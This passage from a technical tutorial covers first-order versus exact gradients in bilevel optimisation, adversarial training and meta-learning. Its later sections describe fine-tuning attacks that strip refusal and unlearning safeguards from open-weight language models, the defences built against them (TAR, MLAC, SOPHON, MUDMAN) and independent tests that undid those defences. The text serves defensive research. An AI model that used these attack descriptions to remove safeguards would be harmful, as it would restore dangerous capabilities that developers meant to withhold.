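The first term is a linear approximation to the loss, and the second keeps δ close to z. The solution is a single gradient step of size 1/ρ, with any pixel outside the box moved back to its edge:

δ* = clip( z + ∇_δℓ(θ, z)/ρ )

For pixels that stay inside the box, the derivative of δ* with respect to the weights is the mixed second derivative of the loss divided by ρ. For pixels at the edge it is zero. The outer gradient is therefore

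∂ℓ/∂θ + (1/ρ) ∇²_{θδ}ℓ(θ, z) m

where m is the input gradient at δ* with the entries for clipped pixels set to zero. The added term, the implicit gradient, requires one more differentiation but no linear system, since the quadratic penalty makes the inner Hessian a multiple of the identity.

If no pixel reaches the edge, this is the same as unrolling one ordinary ascent step. In the example θδ − ½δ² with z = 0 and ρ = 2, the search reaches δ = 0.5θ. The direct term is 0.5θ and the implicit gradient adds 0.25θ, for a total of 0.75θ, which matches the first row of the earlier table.

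In *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization*, Qiu, Khanduri and Liu (2026) compared FAST-BAT with the two other fast methods and their own method, LeGo-BiO. They trained a PreActResNet-18, a medium-sized image classifier, on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| FAST-AT | 73.34% | 32.56% |
| FAST-AT-GA | 71.40% | 36.44% |
| FAST-BAT | 76.04% | 39.84% |
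| LeGo-BiO | 77.18% | 39.08% |

FAST-BAT's robust accuracy was 7.3 percentage points higher than FAST-AT's, and it was also more accurate on unperturbed images. FAST-AT had not collapsed in this comparison, since its robust accuracy was far above zero. The comparison therefore shows that FAST-BAT improves robustness in an ordinary run, but not whether it prevents catastrophic overfitting.

It also does not show how much of the improvement comes from the implicit gradient, because FAST-BAT changes the inner search too. Separating the two effects would require running FAST-BAT's search with a stop-gradient on the result. Mądry and colleagues reached 44 to 46% without an implicit gradient, but they used more attack steps, different networks and possibly a different test attack.

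LeGo-BiO is designed for an attacker whose loss and method are unknown. It changes one weight, reruns the attack, and uses the resulting change in the perturbation to estimate one column of dδ/dθ. It then combines this estimate with the gradients of the outer loss, which it can compute exactly. A full pass over d weights needs d + 1 responses from the attacker, by Qiu and colleagues' count. A PreActResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so the method needs a shortcut at this scale, such as updating only a fraction of the weights at a time. The gap of 0.76 points between LeGo-BiO and FAST-BAT is small, and the table gives no margins of error.

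### Perturbing the weights instead of the input

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method from 2020, applies the same idea to the weights. It looks for weights at which the loss stays low after any small change, in the hope that they will also work better on new data:

minimise over θ: max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of L(θ + δ)

Cevher lists this problem next to adversarial training because both have the same min–max form. SAM approximates the inner maximum with one step of length r along the gradient. The perturbation is ru, where u = g₀/‖g₀‖ and g₀ is the gradient at θ. As in first-order MAML, SAM then computes the gradient g at the shifted weights θ + ru, with a stop-gradient on the perturbation but not on θ, and uses g to update the original weights θ.

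Differentiating the perturbation as well would give

g + (r/‖g₀‖) H (I − uuᵀ) g

where H is the Hessian at θ. The matrix I − uuᵀ removes the part of g that is parallel to the perturbation. At a true maximum on the edge of the permitted ball, g is parallel to the perturbation, so nothing remains and the second-order term is zero. This is Danskin's theorem again.

After a single step, the term SAM drops is usually not zero. For small r it is of order r², while SAM's change to the ordinary gradient is of order r, so SAM keeps the main effect. But the dropped term is divided by ‖g₀‖, so it can become large near a minimum, where the ordinary gradient is small.

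The table compares both gradients with the gradient of the true worst-case loss for L = ½(θ₁² + 10θ₂²) and r = 0.05.

| Weights | SAM's gradient | With second-order term | True worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.1) | (1.035, 1.354) | (1.030, 1.410) | (1.030, 1.403) |
| (0.1, 0.01) | (0.135, 0.454) | (0.079, 1.016) | (0.109, 0.592) |

Adding the second-order term reduces the error from 0.050 to 0.007 in the first row but increases it from 0.14 to 0.43 in the second. The gradient at (0.1, 0.01) has equal components along both weights, but the worst perturbation points mainly along the steep one, so the single step ends far from the maximum. Ablin and colleagues' result that differentiating the search roughly squares the error holds only when the search is already close to the optimum. The formula with the second-order term is still the exact derivative of the loss after SAM's one step,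 but that loss may be a poor approximation of the worst-case loss.

Some researchers also use SAM to protect models against later changes to their weights. *Downgrade to Upgrade* (Lang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes its use in unlearning, which removes specific knowledge from a language model. A small worst-case perturbation represents an attacker's fine-tuning of the model to restore that knowledge.

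### Adversarial robustness in few-shot learning

Adversarial training adds a third level, an attack that perturbs the images, to MAML's two loops. In *On Fast Adversarial Robustness Adaptation in Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) asked whether the attack has to be in both loops.

They trained on MiniImagenet tasks with five classes and one example of each, using a ten-step PGD attack. One version included attacks in both the inner loop and the outer objective, while the other included them only in the outer objective. The two versions were almost equally robust on 2,400 new tasks over a range of attack strengths. Both were much more robust than ordinary MAML, but slightly less accurate on unperturbed images.

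Adding attacks when the network adapts to a new task also made little difference. Starting from the weights trained with attacks only in the outer objective, standard adaptation gave 40.9% accuracy without an attack and 22.9% under attack. Adaptation with attacks gave 39.6% and 23.5%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the starting weights already contain robust features, which adaptation preserves. They also tested adversarial querying, an earlier method whose outer objective uses only perturbed images. It was about 2 points more robust than their version but 11 points less accurate on unperturbed images.

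Leaving attacks out of the inner loop also simplifies the hypergradient. An attack in the outer objective maximises the outer loss, so Danskin's theorem justifies stopping the gradient at the perturbed images. The theorem does not apply to the adaptation steps, which minimise the loss on different examples, so first-order MAML has the same kind of bias here as in ordinary few-shot learning.

If the inner loop also contains attacks, exact MAML needs second derivatives of the worst-case loss, and Danskin's theorem covers only first derivatives. In the example θδ − ½δ², maximizing over δ gives a worst-case loss of ½θ², whose second derivative is 1. A program that treats δ as constant computes 0, even if the search has found the exact maximum.

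An attacker can also target the adaptation itself. Xu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Yet Meta Learning Can Adapt Fast, It Can Also Break Easily*, slightly alter a few training images in a task so that the adapted network fails on new, unaltered ones. Their tasks had five classes with five images each. To choose the changes, they backpropagate through all of MAML's adaptation steps to the pixels and repeat this 100 times. The table shows accuracy on MiniImagenet for tasks on which the network did well before the attack.

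| Altered images out of 25 | 1 adaptation step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 64.8% | 66.5% |
| 1 | 48.2% | 55.6% | 56.6% |
| 5 | 25.6% | 33.0% | 40.6% |
| 10 | 16.2% | 20.4% | 22.8% |

Random changes of the same size had almost no effect. Xu and colleagues say the attack needs higher-order gradients, because first-order attacks have little influence on the adapted network when MAML takes more steps. They give no separate results for first-order attacks, so the size of the difference is unknown. The table also shows that extra adaptation steps weaken the full attack, so if a first-order attack weakened with more steps, that would not by itself show that the first-order gradient is the cause.

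The structure of the problem nevertheless supports their claim. The altered pixels affect the final loss only through the adaptation steps, so stopping the gradient at those steps leaves the attacker with a gradient of exactly zero. An attacker without second derivatives would need a substitute objective, such as raising the training loss on the altered images at the starting weights. That objective does not measure how the changes affect the adapted network on other images.

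## Training model weights to resist later fine-tuning

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and fine-tune them. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) notes that a few steps of fine-tuning can remove the usual safeguards, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests or to unlearn dangerous knowledge. Training a model to resist fine-tuning simulates this attack in the inner loop, so that the safeguard survives a real one.

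### An inner loop that the developer wants to fail

The outer variable θ is the full set of weights that the developer will release. Tamirisa and colleagues write the problem as

minimise over θ: λ_TR · E[ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

where attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and the average runs over different attacks. L_TR is low if the safeguard still works on the attacked weights, and L_retain is low if the model is still useful before any attack. The two factors λ set the balance. Without the second term, a developer could solve the problem by overwriting the model with noise.

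The derivatives are the same as in MAML, because θ is a set of starting weights, but the losses differ. In few-shot learning, both loops lower the loss on the same task, so the outer loop searches for weights close to a solution. Here the inner loop lowers the loss on harmful data, and the outer loop searches for weights from which the inner loop cannot do so. In the one-weight model from earlier sections, first-order MAML moves the starting weight from 0 to 0.35, towards the target. A developer who wants this fine-tuning to fail can reverse the sign of the outer gradient, which moves the starting weight to −0.35.

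An attacker chooses how long to fine-tune and will probably take far more steps than the developer can simulate in the inner loop, so short-horizon bias is harder to avoid than in few-shot learning.

No training method can stop an attacker who has enough data and computing power to build a model from scratch. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) therefore compares the best performance an attacker can reach by fine-tuning the released model on n examples with the best they can reach by starting from random weights on the same examples. If fine-tuning the released model does no better, the model gives the attacker no advantage. Tamirisa and colleagues instead limit the attacker's budget, for example to 500 fine-tuning steps.

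### MLAC

Henderson and colleagues tested their method, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), on short professional biographies. The model had to remain good at identifying a person's profession but resist fine-tuning to identify the person's gender. They replaced all pronouns with "they" and "their" because otherwise even a randomly initialised model learned to identify gender with over 90% accuracy from ten examples.

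The inner loop fine-tunes the model on gender identification for K steps. The outer loop then raises the average gender loss over those K steps and lowers the profession loss. It also trains the simulated attacker's learning rate and final classification layer in the opposite direction, to make the attack stronger.

Raising the loss of a two-class classifier can produce a model that always gives the wrong answer, which an attacker can turn into a perfect classifier by swapping the labels. MLAC therefore fits the best linear correction to the model's outputs before it computes the gender loss, so that swapping the labels does not raise that loss. This correction improved resistance slightly.

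Henderson and colleagues trained BERT-tiny, a very small language model, for 50,000 outer steps. They then gave the attacker 50 attempts to find good fine-tuning settings, with up to 1,000 steps per attempt, and repeated the search six times. An earlier version of the paper, *Self-Destructing Models* (Mitchell, Henderson and colleagues, 2022), plots the results for inner loops of 0, 4 and 16 steps and for attackers with 20 to 200 examples. With 16 inner steps, the attacker did hardly better than with a randomly initialised model. With neither an inner loop nor the correction for swapped labels, the training had no apparent effect on the attacker's performance.

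Henderson and colleagues do not state whether they kept second derivatives, but their set-up suggests that they did. They built the inner loop with higher, a software library for differentiating through training steps. According to its documentation, *Top-Level Functions*, the library by default keeps the information needed to backpropagate through the inner loop. Turning this off would have cut the path from the outer loss to the attacker's learning rate, which MLAC trains. This evidence is indirect, because a stop-gradient on the inner gradients alone would have removed the second derivatives but left that path open. MLAC is probably an example of full unrolling, which was feasible because the model was tiny and the inner loop short.

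### SOPHON

Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to image classifiers and image generators in *SOPHON*. They say they use the first-order approximation to reduce computation. Their method alternates between ordinary training on the permitted data and updates that make the model resist fine-tuning on the forbidden data. Each resistance update simulates 50 steps of that fine-tuning, adds up a loss measured after every step, and applies the first-order gradient to the original weights. They ran 800 rounds on three GPUs with 80 GB of memory each.

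Deng and colleagues found that cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, is a poor choice when the aim is to raise the loss. If p is the probability that the model assigns to the correct class, the derivative of cross-entropy with respect to that class's score has size 1 − p. This grows as the model gets worse, so the outer loop can diverge. They replace cross-entropy with −log(1 − p), whose derivative has size p. At p = 0.01, the derivatives have sizes 0.99 and 0.01, so the replacement slows the outer loop once the model is bad enough.

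A second replacement trains the model to assign the same probability to every class. It needs no labels. It also blocks every classification task on the forbidden images, whereas the first replacement blocks only the task that the labels define. For image generators, which learn to predict the noise in an image, the outer loop trains the model to predict zero on forbidden images.

In the main experiment, the classifier had learned ten easy image classes and was trained to resist fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10% accuracy. After 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, its CIFAR-10 accuracy was between 10.4% and 15.2%, depending on the attack. The unprotected model reached up to 85.1%, and a model trained from scratch for the same number of steps reached 62.7%. Accuracy on the original ten classes fell from 99.6% to 96.2%. Across several other network architectures, the highest accuracy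 after an attack of this length was 18.0%.

The protected classifier was therefore a worse starting point than random weights, which meets Henderson and colleagues' standard for attacks of this length. It also resisted attacks 100 times longer than the simulated ones, although its training used only first-order gradients.

### How TAR trains a large language model

Tamirisa and colleagues developed TAR (tampering attack resistance) for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with 8 billion weights. They first install an ordinary safeguard, then train the model so that the safeguard survives fine-tuning. To restrict dangerous knowledge, the initial safeguard pushes the model's internal representation of each token in the relevant texts towards a fixed random vector.

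The second phase needs a gradient through the attack. Tamirisa and colleagues write the attacked weights as

attack(θ) = θ + attack′(θ)

where attack′(θ) is the total displacement over all the fine-tuning steps. They then apply a straight-through estimator, which uses the true value of a function in the forward pass but a simple substitute for its derivative in the backward pass. In this case the program treats the displacement as a constant, which is the identity rule of first-order MAML, so the outer gradient is ∇L_TR at the attacked weights. Tamirisa and colleagues chose this rule because differentiating through the attack may not be feasible.

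One outer step works as follows:

1. Copy the weights and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps with a randomly chosen simulated attack.
2. At regular intervals along the way, for example every four steps, compute the gradient of L_TR at the copy's current weights and add it to a running sum.
3. Discard the copy and compute the gradient of L_retain at the original weights θ.
4. Update θ with the weighted sum of the two gradients.

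TAR repeats this 750 times to restrict knowledge. The outer loss L_TR rewards high entropy in the attacked model's predictions on dangerous text, so it is lowest when the model assigns equal probability to every possible next token. Using the negative of the attacker's loss as L_TR worked badly, for reasons covered in the next section. L_retain combines the usual language-modelling loss on harmless text with a penalty for changing the model's internal representations of that text.

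The second step saves computation because every point on the path is also the end of a shorter attack. A single run of 64 steps therefore provides 16 attacks, of 4, 8, 12 and so on up to 64 steps, which would take 544 fine-tuning steps to simulate separately. The attacks are not independent, but they train the model to resist at every stage of an attack, not only at the end. With this spacing, an outer step takes about 81 gradient computations, of which 64 are for the attack, 16 for L_TR and one for L_retain.

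TAR saves memory by backpropagating at each point separately and keeping only a running sum of the gradients. The alternative, feasible with a small model, is to add up the losses from all the points and backpropagate once, but this requires keeping the intermediate results of every forward pass until the end. TAR can sum the separate gradients because the identity rule applies each one to θ unchanged.

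Even so, training took eight 80 GB GPUs, or 640 GB in total, and the program had to move the outer optimiser's state to main memory while the inner loop ran. With full unrolling, the weights and both of Adam's running averages for 64 inner steps would take up about 3 TB at two bytes per number, nearly five times what those GPUs hold.

Tamirisa and colleagues also follow the advice of Nichol and colleagues to compute the outer loss on examples that the inner loop has not used. They reserve a fifth of the dangerous text for L_TR and use the rest for the simulated attacks.

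### TAR's results

The main test uses WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. The questions measure expert knowledge that is related to dangerous knowledge but not itself dangerous. The table shows accuracy after attack, averaged over 26 different 500-step attacks in biosecurity and 24 in each of the other subjects. General knowledge is pre-attack accuracy on a broad exam benchmark, excluding the subjects closest to the restricted one. RMU and LLMU are earlier unlearning methods. Guessing gives 25% throughout.

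| Subject | Safeguard | General knowledge | Restricted subject, before attack | Restricted subject, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | None | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| | RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 |
| | LLMU | 65.5 | 29.9 | 61.3 |
| | TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
| Chemical security | None | 68.2 | 47.8 | 47.8 |
| | RMU | 67.6 | 27.5 | 46.0 |
| | LLMU | 67.0 | 30.1 | 44.3 |
| | TAR | 56.5 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
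| Cybersecurity | None | 68.2 | 46.4 | 46.4 |
| | RMU | 66.8 | 29.5 | 42.2 |
| | LLMU | 66.1 | 27.6 | 41.3 |
| | TAR | 60.7 | 23.6 | 28.6 |

All three methods hide the knowledge about equally well before an attack. Afterwards, the RMU model has recovered most of it. In biosecurity, its accuracy above chance is 88% of the undefended model's, compared with 22% for TAR.

An attacker needs only one successful attack, so the worst result matters more than the average. Most attacks on the TAR models left accuracy close to the guessing rate, but a few restored much higher accuracy.

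TAR's resistance also comes with a large loss of general ability. In biosecurity, general-knowledge accuracy falls from 67.3% to 54.7%, a drop equal to 30% of the undefended model's score above guessing. A smaller weight λ_TR reduces this loss. With λ_TR = 1 instead of 4, general-knowledge accuracy was 62.5% and biosecurity accuracy after attack was 39.9%. Raising λ_TR from 1 to 4 therefore lowered biosecurity accuracy after attack by 4.7 points and general-knowledge accuracy by 7.8 points.

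Tamirisa and colleagues tested the two phases separately. With only the initial safeguard, the model scored 27.3% in biosecurity before an attack and 61.6% afterwards. With only the second phase, it scored 47.3% before and 35.5% afterwards. Nearly all the resistance to fine-tuning therefore comes from the second phase, while the first mainly hides the knowledge in the model as released.

TAR's resistance also depends on which attacks are simulated during training. One kind of attack had broken earlier versions of TAR, so Tamirisa and colleagues added a 64-step version of it to the training. Average accuracy after the 500-step versions of that attack fell from 58.7% to 29.7%, and the average over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. This shows that developers can repair a known weakness, but it also suggests that TAR may not protect against attacks unlike those in training.

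Harmless fine-tuning still works. Training the biosecurity model on economics texts raised its economics accuracy from 59.7% to 64.7% and its biosecurity accuracy only from 28.1% to 30.1%. But after an attack that fails to recover the restricted knowledge, the model's general knowledge is also low. A user could therefore damage the model by accident if some restricted material got into its fine-tuning data.

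TAR was less successful at protecting refusals. Here L_TR is a preference loss, which is low if the attacked model assigns a higher probability to a refusal than to a harmful answer. After 100 outer steps, Tamirisa and colleagues ran five attacks, each making ten passes through 541 examples. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded and a conversational ability score out of 10.

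| Model | Harmful requests, before attack | Harmful requests, after attack | Conversation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 14.7 | 72.5 | 8.1 |
| TAR | 31.4 | 63.9 | 6.3 |

The TAR model complied less often after an attack, but more than twice as often before one. For a developer who expects many ordinary users and few attackers, this could make the model less safe overall. Tamirisa and colleagues optimised only for behaviour after the attack, so they suggest starting from a stronger initial safeguard.

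### Longer simulated attacks

To test how the inner loop's length affects resistance, Tamirisa and colleagues trained biosecurity models with inner loops of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, then attacked each for 1,000 steps on text not used in training. In every case the attacker's loss stayed high for a while before it dropped, and with longer inner loops this plateau was higher and lasted longer. Henderson and colleagues had seen the same trend with MLAC.

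In one run against TAR trained with 64 inner steps, the attacker's loss stayed above 7 for all 1,000 steps of the attack, while an attack on LLMU took fewer than 20 steps to reach the range where knowledge returns. But beyond 500 steps, TAR's resistance varied between runs (see the next section).

In first-order training, a longer inner loop simulates a real attack more closely, but it also makes the identity a worse approximation to the inner loop's Jacobian. The first effect seems to have been stronger in this range. The extra steps take more time but no more memory, so a developer who uses first-order gradients can increase resistance by using more computation.

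Tamirisa and colleagues also adapted the two earlier methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They had to cap the loss that MLAC's outer loop raises, because training diverged without a cap.

| Subject | Method | General knowledge | Restricted subject, before attack | Restricted subject, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | Adapted MLAC | 49.1 | 31.2 | 50.6 |
| | Adapted SOPHON | 27.2 | 24.0 | 28.3 |
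| | TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
| Chemical security | Adapted MLAC | 47.8 | 29.9 | 33.6 |
| | Adapted SOPHON | 23.3 | 26.2 | 26.1 |
| | TAR | 56.5 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
| Cybersecurity | Adapted MLAC | 36.0 | 26.6 | 35.1 |
| | Adapted SOPHON | 24.4 | 24.6 | 30.4 |
| | TAR | 60.7 | 23.6 | 28.6 |

The adapted SOPHON has the lowest biosecurity accuracy after an attack only because training ruined the model, leaving its general-knowledge accuracy near the guessing rate. The adapted MLAC preserved less general knowledge than TAR and resisted attacks less well in all three subjects. These results do not show that first-order gradients are better than exact ones for this purpose, because the methods also have different outer losses and Tamirisa and colleagues adapted the rival methods themselves.

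### MUDMAN

*Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (Sondej, Yang and colleagues, 2025) removes the separate inner loop. Its program keeps one attacked copy of the model alongside the main model. In each round, it trains the copy for one step on the text to forget, computes an unlearning gradient at the copy's weights, and applies that gradient to the main model. It replaces the copy with a new one at regular intervals.

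MUDMAN uses the identity rule with a further approximation. In TAR, the attack always starts from the current weights. MUDMAN keeps updating the main model after copying it, so the copy shows the result of attacking a slightly older model. Sondej and colleagues found that this worked better than finishing an inner loop before each update.

Before applying the unlearning gradient, MUDMAN rescales it to a fixed length, because the gradients become very small late in training. It then sets to zero every entry whose sign differs from that of the retaining gradient, a running average of gradients that preserve the model's other abilities. Sondej and colleagues call this second step disruption masking. It allows a weight to change only if the change should both advance unlearning and preserve those other abilities. They also restrict unlearning to the first layer of each feed-forward block.

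They rely on first-order gradients because of a set of failed experiments. They had tried to slow relearning by directly shrinking the gradients that an attacker would get, and every version did worse than ordinary backpropagation. They consider this consistent with the finding of Finn and colleagues that second derivatives do not improve meta-learning. That finding is weak support, because it comes from few-shot learning and did not hold on every benchmark even there. The failed experiments also did not include MUDMAN with an exact hypergradient.

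Sondej and colleagues hypothesize that the inner loop helps because ordinary unlearning may only switch off the parts of the network that hold the unwanted knowledge. Backpropagation does not reach inactive parts, so unlearning stops before erasing them. Training a copy of the network on the unwanted text switches them on again, so the next gradient can continue erasing them. If this is correct, the inner loop helps mainly by finding weights at which the gradient is informative. First-order gradients would then be enough, since the program would not need to compute how the attack depends on the starting weights.

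Sondej and colleagues tested models with 14 million, 135 million and 1 billion weights. They ran hundreds of trials per method to find good settings, used the same amount of computation for every method, and rejected trials that damaged the model's other abilities. They report that MUDMAN outperformed TAR by 40%. However, they tested a simplified version of Tamirisa and colleagues' TAR, which used the single loop and had no initial safeguard.

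Disruption masking accounted for most of the improvement. The attacked copy usually helped, but it made no difference in an experiment on unlearning cruelty instead of knowledge.

### Simulating the later part of an attack

Kang, Park and Ahn (*Beyond User-Side Defenses*, 2026) separate the effect of the horizon from that of the gradient rule. They study tools that let artists add an almost invisible pattern to their pictures before publishing them. A developer can train an image model to react to this pattern so that any attempt to edit a protected picture produces a useless result. An attacker tries to remove this safeguard by fine-tuning the model.

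The short-horizon version is first-order MAML with three or five inner steps. The long-horizon version also runs a simulated attack once per training epoch (a pass through the training images). This attack lasts a whole epoch, and the program records the total displacement Δ of the weights. Until the next epoch, every inner loop starts from θ + Δ instead of θ. The program treats Δ as a constant, so it never backpropagates through the long attack, and each outer step still takes only three or five inner steps. The long simulations took 6.5 of the 36 hours of training on a single consumer GPU.

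The table shows how much the edit of a protected picture differs from the edit of the same picture without protection. Higher values mean stronger protection, and a model without protective training scores 0.225. Fidelity, in decibels, measures how closely the model's reproductions of ordinary pictures match those of the original model.

| Training | Protection before attack | After 20 epochs of attack | Fidelity |
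|---|---|---|---|
| Protective training only | 0.751 | 0.118 | 30.9 dB |
| With short-horizon simulation | 0.764 | 0.107 | 29.8 dB |
| With long-horizon simulation | 0.743 | 0.622 | 25.7 dB |

The short simulation gave no resistance, and the attack removed the protection within one epoch. With the long simulation, most of the protection remained after 20 epochs. Both versions use first-order gradients, so second derivatives cannot explain the difference. The long version's approximation is actually cruder, because it assumes that a change in the starting weights survives an epoch of fine-tuning unchanged.

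Kang and colleagues found that simulating an attack with three or five inner steps moved the weights 2 to 4% as far as ten epochs of the real attack did, while the epoch-long simulation moved them 59% as far. The short and long simulations differed less in direction, with cosine similarities to the real attack of about 0.17 and 0.20. So the short inner loop trained the model to resist only the very beginning of an attack.

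The drop in fidelity from 30.9 to 25.7 dB roughly triples the squared error for everyone who uses the model. The size of the benefit is also uncertain. A second training run with the same settings kept a protection score of 0.495 instead of 0.622. Kang and colleagues tested only one kind of attack, which they did not tune against the defence. They describe the result as a delay for an attacker with one consumer GPU, "not security".

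## How the first-order gradient fails in fine-tuning resistance

TAR, the defence for language models in the previous section, treats the displacement caused by a simulated attack as a constant. Its gradient therefore contains no information about how different released weights would change the attack. In few-shot learning, this omission often reduces accuracy only slightly. But in fine-tuning resistance, one of the developer's main options is to slow the attacker down, and the first-order gradient understates the benefit of doing so.

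### Half of the attacker's progress

Let L be the attacker's loss, and suppose the developer wants L to be high after K attack steps of size α. One small step of gradient descent lowers L by about α‖∇L‖², so

L(θ_K) ≈ L(θ) − Kα‖∇L(θ)‖²

The developer can raise the loss after the attack by choosing weights with a higher initial loss, or with a smaller gradient, which slows the attacker's learning. A smaller gradient matters more in a long attack, because K, the number of attack steps, multiplies its effect.

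The derivative of ‖∇L‖² is 2H∇L, where H is the Hessian of L. The first-order gradient is ∇L at the attacked weights, which the Taylor expansion from the section on Reptile approximates. To first order in α, the two gradients are

exact: ∇L − 2KαH∇L

first-order: ∇L − KαH∇L

The first-order gradient contains only half of the derivative of the attacker's progress. For small steps, it equals the exact gradient for an attack half as long. A developer who simulates a 64-step attack would in effect prepare for a 32-step one, and would put too much weight on raising the loss at the start of the attack.

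The final version of TAR uses an outer loss L_TR that differs from the attacker's loss. The expansion is then

L_TR(θ_K) ≈ L_TR(θ) − Kα ∇L_TR·∇L

and the derivative of the inner product is H_TR∇L + H∇L_TR, where H_TR is the Hessian of L_TR. First-order training keeps H_TR∇L, which helps to find weights where the same displacement does less damage to the safeguard. It drops H∇L_TR, which contains the effect of the weights on the attacker's gradient. The two terms can differ in size and direction, so the missing share is no longer exactly half.

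Danskin's theorem justifies the stop-gradient in adversarial training, but it applies only when the inner loop has converged. If an attack converges to a minimum of L and the developer's loss is −L, the outer gradient is zero with or without the stop-gradient. The developer therefore gets a training signal only from attacks that have not converged, which the theorem does not cover.

*Personalized Federated Reinforcement Learning via Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (2026) shows that the bias shrinks in proportion to the step size. Reducing the step size is less useful in fine-tuning resistance than in few-shot learning, because the attacker, rather than the developer, decides how the network will adapt. Simulating gentler attacks would make the gradient more accurate, but only for attacks weaker than the ones the network must resist.

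### A derivative with the wrong sign

A small example shows that the first-order derivative can even have the wrong sign. It illustrates the mechanism and is not evidence about language models. Let the attacker's loss be

½su²

The attacker trains u. The scale s stays fixed during the attack, but the developer chooses it before release. Each attack step multiplies u by 1 − αs, so after K steps the loss is

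F(s) = ½su²(1 − αs)^{2K}

Its derivatives with respect to s are

exact: ½u²(1 − αs)^{2K−1} [1 − (2K + 1)αs]

first-order: ½u²(1 − αs)^{2K}

For αs below 1, the exact derivative has the same sign as 1 − (2K + 1)αs, while the first-order derivative is always positive. The table uses α = 0.1, u = 1 and one attack step.

| s | Loss before attack | Loss after attack | Exact derivative | First-order derivative |
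|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.640 | 0.160 | 0.320 |
| 3.33 | 1.67 | 0.741 | 0 | 0.222 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 0.625 | −0.125 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 0.160 | −0.140 | 0.020 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A larger s raises the loss for every u except zero, but it also makes the loss steeper, so the attacker gets closer to the minimum with each step. Above s = 3.33, the faster learning outweighs the higher starting loss. The first-order derivative leaves out the faster learning, so a developer who follows it in small steps from s = 5 will raise s towards 10. At s = 10, the loss before the attack is twice as high as at s = 5, but a single attack step reduces it to zero.

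The exact and first-order derivatives have opposite signs once αs exceeds a threshold, which falls from 1/3 for a one-step attack to 1/129 for a 64-step attack. At s = 0.2 and K = 64, the exact derivative is −0.061 and the first-order derivative is +0.038.

Here, s is not part of the inner loop's starting point, so first-order training keeps only the direct term. *Optimization Encoders* (2026) derives the same result for a network whose weights stay fixed while an inner loop fits a small set of variables to each input. The result also applies to any released weights that an attacker leaves unchanged.

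The first-order derivative with respect to s also has the wrong sign when the attacker trains both s and u. For one step from s = 5 and u = 1, the exact derivative is −0.1225 and the first-order derivative is +0.125. However, both rules also increase u, and the u component is by far the larger part of both gradients, so the first-order gradient as a whole still points in a useful direction. The wrong sign would matter more if the developer could not change u without damaging the model's other abilities.

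### Where TAR fell short

Tamirisa and colleagues first tried an outer loss that raised the attacker's cross-entropy, with a cap to prevent divergence. The model learned to produce a very high loss at the start of the simulated attack, but the attacker lowered it within a few steps and it stayed low. They describe the aim as keeping the attacker's loss flat at a high value instead of only raising its starting point.

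Replacing the cross-entropy with entropy largely solved this problem. Over 750 outer steps, the entropy became high at every point of the simulated attack. In a test attack, the entropy stayed close to its maximum for about 200 steps, roughly three times as long as the simulated attacks in training.

The resistance was less reliable in longer attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues repeated a 1,000-step attack five times, changing only the order of the training data. The attacker's loss stayed on a plateau for about 500 steps in every run, then varied widely between runs. This variation was not visible in their first release because an error in a software library had overridden the random seeds, so the test attacks reused data orders from the model's training. Tamirisa and colleagues found the error after another research group noticed that the results changed with the data order.

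They also found that a dataset meant to preserve the model's general abilities contained a significant amount of restricted material. Models trained on it could reveal restricted knowledge without any fine-tuning. After they cleaned the data and retrained with the same method and settings, this weakness disappeared, so the gradient rule had not caused it.

TAR's resistance also depended on which attackers it had simulated, as the previous section described. Even the final version resisted some attacks less well when their settings fell outside the simulated range.

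### TamperBench

Independent tests of TAR have had less favourable results. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tampered with 21 open-weight models in nine ways. For each model and attack, they tried 40 configurations and kept the one that made the model most harmful while lowering its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by no more than 10%. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied with harmful requests and how specific and convincing its answers were.

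The TAR model that Tamirisa and colleagues released reached a worst-case harmfulness of about 0.76, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model. But before any attack, it scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, while the undefended model scored about 0.45. About 8 percentage points of this loss came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers.

Hossain and colleagues also trained three models themselves with TAR's default settings. Average harmfulness after malicious attacks fell from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but TAR had no effect on Llama-3-8B or Qwen3-8B.

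They then tuned a second implementation of TAR against a weakened attack of at most 64 steps on data that was only 2% harmful. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, tuning lowered harmfulness after this attack from 0.39 to 0.22. But it gave no useful protection against the full-strength attack, after which harmfulness was at least 0.82 on every model, with or without tuning.

These tests measure refusals, so they do not show how TamperBench's search would affect TAR's knowledge restrictions. TAR had been less successful at protecting refusals than at restricting knowledge even in its developers' own experiments. Later evaluators, among them Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, have undone TAR and similar defences, including those that restrict knowledge.

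### Competing explanations

The biased gradient is one possible cause of these failures. Others are an unsuitable outer loss, a short inner loop, too narrow a range of simulated attackers, and limits on what any set of released weights can guarantee. Several of these causes could be present at once.

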